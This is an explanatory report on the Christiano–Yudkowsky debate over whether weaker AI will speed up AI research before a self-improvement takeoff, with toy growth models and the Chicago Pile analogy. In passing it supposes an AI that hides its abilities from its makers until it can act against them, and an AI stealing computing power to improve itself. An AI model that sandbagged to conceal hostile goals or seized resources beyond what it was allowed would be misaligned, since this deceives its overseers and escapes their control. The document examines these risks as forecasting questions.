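# Will weaker AI speed up AI research before a self-improvement takeoff?

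## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about the period just before AI systems can improve themselves very fast. Christiano expects somewhat weaker systems to speed up AI research well before then, so that the field's pace doubles over about a year, then over six months, then over three months. Yudkowsky thinks the weaker systems may make little difference, and that AI could go from mediocre to great at improving AI in a month, or an hour.

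Both start from the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better still. The statistician I. J. Good described where this might lead in a 1965 paper, which Yudkowsky quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

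Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses computer chips as an example. For decades, human engineers doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. If the engineers thought a million times faster, the next doubling should take less time, and simple division gives 47 seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this figure is far too low because inputs other than thought would limit progress at such speeds. But a field's rate of progress does depend on who does the research, and AI could change who does it.

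Good's argument begins with a machine that already beats everybody at everything, and leaves open what slightly weaker machines will do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A precursor is an AI system slightly weaker than the first one able to set off a takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that a takeoff can happen (Christiano wrote in 2018 that an intelligence explosion seemed very likely), but they disagree about what the precursors will have done by the time it starts.

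### The essay and the exchange

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the now standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He also headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, according to the introduction to Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

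In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the same subject with the economist Robin Hanson before an audience of blog readers. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as industry had, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. Ten years later, Christiano took Hanson's side and added new arguments, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

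*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a blog post published on 24 February 2018, sets out the case. Its core argument is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section. Late that evening, he and Christiano discussed it in an online chat that ran past midnight. MIRI (2021) published the comments and the chat together on 22 November.

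Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing tools that were weak by later standards. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, was new, and Christiano said in the chat that it was still not useful. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought the basic technology for general AI already existed in language models like GPT-3, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, that whoever found out would probably surprise the world, and that they would move very quickly to systems able to save or destroy it.

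### Three parts of the claim

The claim that weaker AI will speed up research first, and so make the takeoff more gradual, has three parts:

1. A precursor will exist. Before any system that can set off a takeoff, there will be one that can do nearly the same things, only somewhat worse or more slowly.
2. The precursor will go to work on AI research, with people or alone, and research will run faster.
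3. The takeoff will therefore be flatter. When it begins, the pace of progress will not be far above the pace just before.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold, and Yudkowsky has a different objection to each.

Whether a precursor will exist depends on what "slightly weaker" means. Yudkowsky grants that every invention has a predecessor made of nearly the same parts. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. But he denies that nearly the same parts give nearly the same abilities, or even a tenth of the effect. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and now has 10% of its stock-market value. Christiano said he had no strong view about shared technology. His claim was about abilities, that "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing."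 His case therefore needs a precursor with similar abilities, and Yudkowsky disputes that one will exist when he argues that a nearly complete system may be useless.

One argument against expecting a precursor to be put to work is deployment lag, the time between when an AI system first exists and when it is widely used. Yudkowsky could easily picture a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate AI research, because the previous versions were no good at it or because large companies had not adopted them. He added a stranger possibility, an AI that wants to act against its makers but cannot yet be sure of hiding this. Such an AI would hold back, so its abilities would not show up in anyone's research output. Christiano called a hard takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI progress, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day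 change their minds. Since the two agree about what would follow, their disagreement on this point is about how people will behave.

The remaining step is the inference from faster research to a flatter takeoff, which Yudkowsky disputes by arguing that feedback has a threshold. In a chain reaction, a tiny change in how many further events each event causes can determine whether the process dies out or runs away. If AI research is like that, every laboratory could use a precursor and research could run twice as fast as before, yet the next system could still set off a jump. Christiano answers that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so it will not start out enormously faster.

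A large measured speedup inside AI companies would be good evidence that useful precursors exist and that people use them. It would be much weaker evidence that the takeoff will be flat, because it is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in the chat, saying that the early events Christiano predicted could happen in all sorts of ways without the later ones following.

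### Coding, researchers and the whole field

Another difficulty in the chat was that "speeding up AI research" can mean very different things. Christiano predicted that at some point AI would make people and machines together twice as good at advancing AI. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow, old-fashioned program would count if it helped lay out one of Google's AI chips, and that chip let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the entire field, given whatever bottlenecks actually occur.

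This report distinguishes three quantities. Coding speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given programming task with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more research value a person produces with AI than without it, with other inputs fixed. Overall research speedup is how many times faster AI progresses as a whole with AI help than without it, after accounting for all bottlenecks.

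Take a researcher who spends four hours of an eight-hour day on code and four on everything else, such as planning experiments and making sense of the results. An AI that doubles coding speed shrinks the same day's work to six hours, an uplift of 1.33. At ten times the coding speed the work takes 4.4 hours, an uplift of 1.82. If the code appears instantly, the other four hours are still there, and the uplift is exactly 2. With s for the share of time spent on code and c for the coding speedup,

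uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/c)

and no value of c, however large, takes this above 1/(1 − s).

The ceiling assumes that each piece of work needs the same mix of coding and other effort as before. In practice people change the mix, which makes the gain harder to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer, who still spends half the day on each kind of work, now finishes four documents and eight code changes. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly.

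These figures differ more when the tools improve more. If a code change takes one hour instead of five, METR calculates an uplift of 1.67 on the old tasks, 3 on the new ones, and 2.24 in value, using one simple assumption about how much the engineer's documents and code are worth together. The engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast, but some of that work is on tasks that were not worth doing when they took longer. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", such as building an interactive dashboard that the project did not much need. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed early in the year also reported a higher uplift in speed (a median of 3) than in value (a median between 1.4 and 2). METR considers value the closer guide to a person's contribution to AI progress, though it is harder for people to judge.

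Researcher uplift can be larger than the resulting speedup of the field. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for people's work and six waiting for training runs on a fixed stock of chips. If unlimited coding speed gives everyone the maximum uplift of 2 from the example above, the project takes eight months, so it runs 1.25 times as fast. These proportions are made up, and AI might also find ways to need fewer training runs, but any bottleneck that AI does not relieve will reduce the speedup in the same way.

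Christiano's prediction is about this last number, overall research speedup, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure it. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first was fine to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano granted that if someone rejects the idea of a speed of AI progress, it is hard to say what automating that progress would mean.

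### Why gradual does not mean slow

Christiano called the takeoff he expects "slow", meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The word is unfortunate, because output now doubles roughly every 25 years, while a slow takeoff in this sense includes four years of growth at about 19% a year, followed by even faster growth.

"Gradual" means that each increase in pace follows on from the last without a sudden jump. It doesn't imply any minimum duration. If the pace of AI research doubles after twelve months, again after six more and again after three more, it is eight times the original after 21 months. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings fit into the next three months. Physical limits would break the pattern somewhere, but the increase is still gradual, and the whole process takes two years. An abrupt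 takeoff could come very late, after decades in which AI did rather little.

Christiano's slogan was that slower takeoff means faster progress, because he expected AI to have large effects sooner if takeoff was slow. Yudkowsky thought the slogan disingenuous because it holds only if superintelligence arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast. He saw no reason to assume this, since in a slow takeoff AI progress might speed up a little earlier but reach superintelligence later.

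The economic test also differs from a test of research speed. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about its usual rate until the end, since regulation keeps most new technology from spreading quickly. He could be right even if research inside a few AI companies accelerates a great deal. In that case, Christiano would be right about research in those companies despite being wrong about the economy.

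By 2026, Christiano's gradualism clearly allowed for short timelines. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that automated AI research could bring a very rapid acceleration very soon. He thought full automation, the point at which AI can do every task in AI research without people, might be several months or several years away. Two months later, in the interview with Patel, he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

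## Christiano's argument that research speeds up step by step

In the 2018 essay, Christiano agrees with his opponents that people can use powerful AI to develop better AI, and that this will lead to runaway growth. But he denies that the runaway growth has to begin with a jump. He argues that before anybody has AI that radically accelerates AI development, they will have AI that accelerates it significantly, and before that, AI that accelerates it slightly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this passage at length.

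Christiano thinks the world has been on a path like this for a long time. He describes its growth as hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling tends to take less time than the last, and he sees AI as another, faster step along the same curve. He expects no sudden jump in what AI can do or in how fast it is improving. The claim about speed is the stronger one, because AI's abilities could rise without a break while their rate of improvement went from slow to very fast overnight, and most people would call that an abrupt takeoff.

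The feedback loop alone doesn't determine whether AI progress will jump or speed up over years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay comparing the two views, treats the old intelligence-explosion argument as a sufficient condition, under which progress will be very fast once AI surpasses people in all the relevant abilities. Progress is much slower now, so it has to speed up somewhere between now and then. Predicting a jump requires the further assumption that self-improvement goes from impossible to possible at some particular level of ability. A prediction that the rise will take years also needs a further assumption, because a continuous rise can be short.

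### The system that doubles the pace

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the same topic in their September chat, Christiano started from his prediction of a system that makes people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. He asked Yudkowsky to assume such a system "by continuity", even if Yudkowsky thought it would never exist, so they could discuss what comes before and after it.

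Continuity supports Christiano's argument less than it seems to. If the pace of research rises continuously from its present level to a thousand times that, it must double along the way, but the doubling could take only an afternoon. The pace of research is also distinct from the AI's abilities, so either can rise smoothly while the other doesn't.

Christiano's prediction is about the whole field's output, including the effect of any bottlenecks, so Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, became the main bottleneck. Christiano answered that the prediction can't come true in that case, "and I will have been wrong."

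Christiano expected the doubling to take a while because of how new technologies usually arrive. He said this depends on whether developers build the first version before or after the point at which it would be a really big deal, and he thought they build it somewhat before. The first demonstration is nearly useless, and then people improve it. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, and a large effect on the speed of coding well before anything like a takeoff.

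### Overtaking at about human speed

Christiano claimed that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He asked why it would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not when doubling them took a year. He compared this to cultural evolution, the passing on of knowledge and habits, which he said should overtake genetic evolution when the two are equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in our ancestors' history that had happened, and doubted that he could translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms.

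In another of their chats, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the point, and Christiano stated it as a claim about timescales: when AI self-improvement takes over, it runs on the same timescale as the human-driven improvement before it. A toy model shows why this is plausible. Let *a* stand for the ability of AI. People add to it at a steady rate *h*, and AI adds to it in proportion to its own ability, with *g* as the proportion:

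da/dt = h + g·a

If AI starts from nothing, the total pace doubles every (ln 2)/g years. With *g* set so that this takes one year, the pace after the first year is twice the original, and AI supplies half of it. The crossover and Christiano's "twice as good" system therefore arrive together. After two years the pace is four times the original, and AI supplies three quarters. People took a year to bring AI up to the crossover, and the next doubling also takes a year. Christiano did expect the curve to bend somewhat around the crossover, as the faster-growing part comes to dominate, but he estimated that AI would take about a year from there to become twice as impactful, not weeks.

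The model gives this result because *g* is the same for weak AI as for strong AI. Suppose instead that AI contributes nothing until *a* reaches some level, and from then on contributes a hundred times as much as people do. Its contribution would then jump even though its underlying ability rose smoothly. Yudkowsky has roughly this case in mind when he says that feedback has a threshold. Christiano's argument therefore requires AI's performance at AI research itself to improve smoothly. In the same chat, he said that one can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human input, and that he expected it to get continuously better at that task.

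The model also adds human and AI contributions together, which treats them as substitutes. Research may be more like a chain of tasks that must all be done. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people must still do the other 10%, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, and automating the last tenth removes that limit all at once. Christiano answered in 2018 that by the time people leave the process, they will be improving its output modestly and will no longer be a sharp bottleneck. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives an imagined version of his argument, in which each breakthrough requires less and less human labour until one requires 0.001 hours, and going from there to zero makes little difference. This is right if the human share shrinks steadily towards nothing, but not if it stays at a tenth for some years and then vanishes.

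### A takeoff in a day and a takeoff in a month

Christiano had a second argument against a very fast takeoff. If some system can take off in a day, he said, then years earlier there was a system that could take off in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". ("Foom" is the participants' word for a very fast takeoff.)

The words "years earlier" matter a great deal here, because continuity implies that the slower system comes first but not how long its lead is. Suppose the system that needs a month is ready on 1 January and its owners start it at once. It finishes around 31 January. A system that needs only a day will still finish sooner if it is ready before 30 January. The slower system therefore finishes first only if it is ready more than 29 days before the faster one.

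If human research steadily shortens the time a takeoff would need, repeating the substitution gives a definite length for the first takeoff to finish. Waiting a month leads to an earlier finish as long as it shortens the takeoff by more than a month, so the first takeoff to finish starts when a month's wait would shorten it by only a month. If human research halves the required time every year, that takeoff lasts 1/ln 2 years, or about 17 months. If human research needs two years to get from a month-long takeoff to a day-long one, which is a fair reading of Christiano's "years", it lasts about seven months. Either way, the takeoff has roughly the same timescale as the human research that led up to it, which is another way to reach the crossover claim.

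For the first takeoff to last one day, human research would have to be cutting the required time by nearly two thirds every day. That sounds absurd if progress is steady, but not if one design change can turn a system that never takes off into one that takes off fast, because then there would have been no earlier system that could take off in a month. The substitution argument is therefore strong against people who accept that takeoff times shrink gradually, but it won't persuade anyone else.

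### Why anyone would run the weaker system

A slower system goes first only if somebody starts it, and Christiano thinks somebody will, mainly because it would be profitable. He argued in the essay that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of absurd profits. He also argued that a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a large military advantage and used it to take the latecomer's property. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes everyone can keep their most powerful systems under control, so that the less powerful ones are safe to use for profit or war.

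Christiano also relies on a difference between what evolution and AI designers select for. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing technology, so a small change might have made them far better at it. AI companies select directly for usefulness, so they should find such changes early. He applied the same reasoning to the idea that AI will suddenly become general, able to learn whatever it needs. If generality is valuable, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it, so the first general systems will be slow, expensive and weaker than people, which makes them the kind of precursor his argument requires.

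Christiano also argued from competition. He said that giant jumps are surprising where many people are making slow, steady progress, and that many people will generally be working on anything worth a lot of money. He offered these rules of thumb in a November debate (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), after Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from far less practice than earlier ones. One outside estimate was that its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as much practice. Yudkowsky thought that a leap of this size, if real, contradicted gradualism. Christiano replied that few people were working on learning Atari games from very little practice, and he guessed that earlier years had brought gains of two and four times anyway.

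Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research rather than an obscure area. "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption," Christiano said. He expected more work to go into any line of research leading to such AI than had gone into language models by 2021. He said a big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his worldview, depending on how big the application was and how uncrowded the area was.

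History gives this some support. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns with aircraft. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. A gun without the latest of these still worked, so progress looked smooth overall. Powered flight arrived abruptly, which the essay attributes mostly to how few people were trying. With so little competition, the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. But the essay's third case is nuclear weapons, which don't work until all the pieces are in place, however many people are trying. A crowded field is therefore good evidence against a surprise from an obscure laboratory, but much weaker evidence against a threshold that all the leading laboratories are approaching together.

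### Twelve months, six months, three months

Christiano's doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months shrink because a faster field gets through the same amount of work sooner. Count research in months of work at the original pace, and treat the pace as rising in steps. The first doubling takes 12 months' work. At twice the pace, the field does the next 12 months' work in six calendar months, and the 12 after that in three. However many doublings there are, they all fit into two years:

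12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months

After 22½ months, research is running at sixteen times its original pace, and a year's worth takes about three weeks. That is an intelligence explosion by any reasonable standard, but gradualism changes how the field gets there. Just before that step, the field is already running at eight times its original pace, and by the time it reaches sixteen it has done four years' worth of research in under two. In an abrupt takeoff starting on the same date, the field would jump straight from its original pace to sixteen times that, with less than two years' worth of research done.

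The intervals between doublings of the pace of research halve if each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. Continuity alone does not imply this, and later doublings may take more research because ideas may get harder to find.

| Research needed for each doubling | Months between doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Every doubling falls within 24 months |
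| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The pace doubles once a year |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | The pace keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |

In all three cases, weaker AI speeds up research first and the acceleration is step by step, but only the top row ends in an explosion. When Christiano talks of hyperbolic growth, he is in effect assuming that row or something near it, and this assumption needs evidence about how research responds to effort.

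### Christiano's exception

The toy model illustrates Christiano's exception, a hard takeoff after people have held back from using AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities. If people improve AI without its help for five years, research keeps to its original pace. By then AI is good enough to contribute about three and a half times as much as people do, so when they start using it, the pace jumps to about 4.5 times the original. After ten years of holding back, it would jump to nearly 8 times. Had people used AI all along, the pace would have reached 32 times the original after five years, with no jump.

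The AI must have gone unused for a reason unrelated to its abilities, because adopting an AI that people had ignored for being no good would not suddenly speed up research. One example would be a law against using AI in AI research that was obeyed for years and then repealed. One company's ethical objections would not matter much if its competitors kept using AI. But if Yudkowsky is right that useful systems will often sit unused, the exception could become the norm.

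### AI research as ordinary work

In 2022 Christiano listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. One disagreement was over whether an AI crosses a crucial threshold when it becomes smart enough to improve itself. Christiano thought it doesn't, and expected AI systems to get better at improving themselves gradually.

He explained why in an exchange with MIRI staff the same year. He argued that improving AI is one of many jobs people do, and that AI should overtake people at it at around the time it overtakes them at other jobs, though the timing would vary a good deal between jobs. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, and admitted that he had made the numbers up. Within AI research, machines would take over some parts while people still added value in others, so the field would speed up over years.

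Christiano also had an answer that allows for a threshold. The feedback factor, *k*, is the average number of further improvements that one improvement causes, and a chain of improvements sustains itself once *k* reaches 1. Christiano expected *k* to exceed 1 well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards but picking up speed. This is consistent because *k* measures how many improvements follow from each one, not how soon they follow. If every improvement leads to 1.1 more and each takes a year, the number of new improvements grows by 10% a year, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

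Christiano saw no reason why AI should be so much better at AI research than at everything else. Yudkowsky had once suggested that human brains have a part specialised for vision but none for code, so an AI with a part for code might program far better than its general intelligence would suggest. Christiano replied that the systems actually learning to program used much the same styles and tools as people, and seemed likely to reach human level in programming at about the same time as in other tasks. He therefore expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other work, and his median guess was about a trillion.

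Christiano was still not certain that takeoff would be slow, even by his own economic definition. He thought growth models and existing trends left a reasonable chance of a fast one. He gave a very low probability to a takeoff that lasts only weeks, or to one that a small team brings about.

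## Yudkowsky's argument that feedback has a threshold

Christiano predicted in a 2018 essay that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that even simple continuous models of self-improvement don't behave this way. His example was a nuclear pile, an early reactor made of stacked bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor is, roughly, the average number of further splits that each split causes. At 0.999, each generation of splits is slightly smaller than the last and any chain eventually dies out, while at 1.001 each generation is slightly larger and the reaction keeps growing. The two piles might differ by a single brick, but Yudkowsky saw "a very huge gap in output behavior" between them.

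This argument grants Christiano that AI designs can improve in small steps, each strengthening the feedback only a little, but holds that the output can still change abruptly. Yudkowsky said that one can always point to some step of a process that is continuous on some level, but that discontinuous things can still happen in the real world. If he is right, gradual improvement in AI designs is weak evidence that their effects will arrive gradually.

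Yudkowsky had already used the pile in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he warned against taking it too literally. A reactor repeats the same event, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. He thought one could still look at a self-improving AI's progress as a whole and ask what its average multiplication factor was. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) added that he intended no argument by analogy. The pile shows how a threshold can work, but we would need other evidence to show that AI research has one.

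### Acceleration below the threshold

In AI research, the feedback factor *k* takes the place of the neutron multiplication factor, with improvements in place of splits. The arithmetic here is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own. It treats all improvements as equal and assumes that they arrive in rounds. One improvement causes *k* more in the next round, those cause *k*² in the round after, and so on:

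1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit.

Suppose that people keep making improvements at a steady rate while *k* stays constant. Each of their improvements eventually leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, so research ends up running at 1/(1 − *k*) times the pace people would manage alone. That is twice the pace when *k* is 0.5, halfway to the threshold, and ten times the pace when *k* is 0.9. So in the model Yudkowsky used against Christiano, research also speeds up a lot before the threshold.

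But this speedup takes time to build. At a *k* of 0.5, research gets 90% of the total gain within about four rounds. At 0.9 that takes about 22 rounds, and at 0.99 about 229. Close to the threshold, most of the gain comes from later rounds. At 0.99, the original improvement and the next nine rounds contribute less than a tenth of it. If *k* passes 1 before the later rounds happen, most of the pre-threshold speedup never appears.

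Suppose a round takes a week and *k* starts at zero. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of what people would manage alone.

| Value of *k* | *k* stops rising there | *k* rises by 0.1 a year | *k* rises by 0.1 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 | No limit | 29 | 4.7 |

If *k* rises by 0.1 a year, the pace doubles five years before *k* reaches the threshold of 1, and is 29 times the original when it gets there. If *k* rises by 0.1 a week, the pace doubles only about four weeks before the threshold and is still below five times the original when *k* reaches it. Eleven weeks later, the pace passes a thousand times the original. In that time, an AI company's managers might meet only two or three times to discuss the doubling. Yet *k* rises steadily in both cases.

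These speedups depend on how much *k* rises per round, while the dates depend on how long a round takes. If rounds took a year and *k* rose by 0.1 a year, the figures in the last column would be the same but spread over ten years, and the pace wouldn't pass a thousand until eleven years after the threshold. So a weak speedup before the threshold doesn't guarantee a sudden takeoff after it.

The totals for *k* = 0.999 and *k* = 1.001 also take many rounds to diverge. After 100 rounds, a single improvement leads to a total of 96 improvements at 0.999 and 106 at 1.001. After 1,000 rounds the totals are 633 and 1,720, and after 10,000 they are 1,000 and 22 million. Ten thousand rounds take less than three hours if each lasts a second, and more than 800 years if each lasts a month. Growth would take far fewer rounds if *k* were well above 1, but the length of each round would matter just as much.

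### What the builders of the first pile measured

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they tracked its approach to the threshold by leaving a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and measuring the foil's radioactivity the next morning. The reading rose as they added layers. In theory it would go to infinity at the threshold, which would make it hard to extrapolate, so they plotted a quantity that would fall to zero there instead. They then extended the plotted line to predict which layer would make the pile critical, meaning able to sustain a chain reaction.

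The same method works in the illustration above, because one divided by the pace of research is 1 − *k*. Suppose AI research ran at 1.25 times its original pace one year, 1.67 times the next, and 2.5 times the year after. The inverses are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. At that rate they would reach zero, which is the threshold, two years after the last measurement. This assumes that *k* rises steadily and that the speedup has time to keep up with it, and neither is certain for AI.

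The pile produced almost no useful power. When it first sustained a reaction, on 2 December, its output was about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Both official accounts put its multiplication factor at 1.0006. Ten days later, the team raised the output to about 200 watts and went no higher, for fear of irradiating people nearby. How important a precursor seems can therefore depend on what people measure. Christiano's prediction is about the pace of research, which corresponds to the neutron count, and a precursor could raise that pace a great deal while adding little to the economy.

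Yudkowsky's remark that a nearly critical pile existed an hour earlier fits the last stage, when the team was pulling out a control rod a little at a time. But a photograph from 24 November shows the pile at around layer 29 of the 57 it had when it became critical, so the neutron count had been climbing for at least a week. By the evening of 1 December, the physicists were nearly sure that the pile would work once they withdrew the rods. How much warning they had depends on whether it is counted from the last pull of the rod or the first rise in the neutron count.

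The pile's behaviour also confirms that changes near the threshold build up slowly. According to the U.S. Government account, the neutron intensity took a rather long time to level off when the last control strip was inserted just far enough to keep the pile below critical. With the strip pulled out a centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

No one has a way to measure feedback in AI research as physicists used indium foil to measure how close the first nuclear reactor was to a self-sustaining reaction. In 2008 an online commenter objected to Yudkowsky that chip engineers already use computers, so progress in chips already feeds on itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed testing this by giving the engineers computers from 1998, or sealed machines from 2018, and seeing how much their progress slowed or sped up. A large effect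 would mean strong feedback. He added that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't say what would happen.

### Fast feedback and slow feedback

The first pile doubled its output every two minutes, which is slow for a nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky explains in the 2013 paper that about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the further decay of the fragments. The immediate neutrons alone gave the pile a multiplication factor of 0.9946, so the reaction needed the late ones to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had matched the pile's overall factor of 1.0006, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

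This means there are two thresholds, one for all the feedback together and a higher one at which the fast feedback can sustain itself alone. In a pile, the gap between them is so small that the pile has to get very close to exploding before it does anything useful. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), from the online supplement to the book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, puts the gap at 0.65%.

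In AI research the gap could be much wider. Some improvements, such as a better prompt or faster code, might lead to others within days, while new chips and large training runs take months or years. Suppose that each improvement causes 0.6 more within days and another 0.6 a year later, so *k* is 1.2 in total. The fast feedback turns each improvement into a total of 2.5 and then stops. Those 2.5 lead to 1.5 the following year, so each year brings one and a half times as many improvements as the last. Research now sustains its own growth, but its pace takes about 20 months to double. If the fast part rises to 0.9, each year brings six times as many improvements as the last. The number of improvements can run away within days only if the fast part reaches 1.

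Christiano's view that *k* will pass 1 well before takeoff makes sense if AI research has a wide gap of this sort. Yudkowsky's view requires either a narrow gap or a design change large enough to carry AI across a wide one.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time one round of the feedback loop takes, and argues that recent models of AI takeoff have neglected it. He shows that if generation time can't shrink below some minimum, AI's abilities can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. They can still grow faster than exponentially, though, so a minimum of an hour would offer little reassurance.

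Yudkowsky expects the fast feedback to dominate because an AI choosing where to invest its effort will prefer the highest return per unit of time. An investment that adds 0.1% to its ability every hour, with each gain reinvested, multiplies that ability about 6,300 times in a year, far more than one that takes a year to multiply it a hundredfold. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its own code and rent or steal computing power before it invests in chip factories. This is persuasive if code improvements compound that quickly. If each one needs a long experiment or a new training run to show that it works, the feedback is slow again.

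### Why Yudkowsky expects large returns

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and describes three possible cases.

If *k* stays below 1, there is an intelligence fizzle. For example, an AI might need exponentially more thought for each further step, so that its gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the gain to 6.915, and another round changes it by less than a ten-thousandth, so progress by AI alone ends almost immediately.

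If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is intelligence combustion. The world economy already behaves roughly like this. It reinvests its discoveries and output, and it has grown more or less exponentially for decades. AIs would take over a growing share of the work, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted an economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

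An intelligence explosion requires fast feedback with *k* well above 1. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this can happen is human evolution. He argues that if better minds had become exponentially harder to make, natural selection should have taken about ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Evolution produced these better minds through random mutation and selection, without planning.

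Yudkowsky then considers a mind that improves itself. Natural selection raised human intelligence at a fairly steady rate, but selection itself didn't improve as humans got smarter. A self-improving AI would use each gain to help make the next one. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI will either get stuck without outside help, as every AI had when he wrote, or break through into a fast intelligence explosion. He accepts that some minds in between will improve themselves slowly and steadily, as a kind of precursor. He thinks the border between the two outcomes "need not be wide", and that any mind on it would be moving towards the explosion.

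Evolution is better evidence that large returns are possible than that the border is narrow. A steady climb from *Homo erectus* to modern humans is some evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce better brains. We can't use it to estimate how many months an AI company would spend with systems that can help with research but can't yet carry it on alone.

The paper also describes ways an AI could cross the border quickly. Researchers might make a breakthrough that lets it understand and redesign more of itself, or someone with money might run an existing method on far more computing power than anyone had before. In the second case, *k* might rise a long way in a day even though the design hardly changes. In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky imagined developers assembling the parts of a general intelligence and then giving it a hundred times as many processors, so that it had more effective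 brainpower than the people who designed it.

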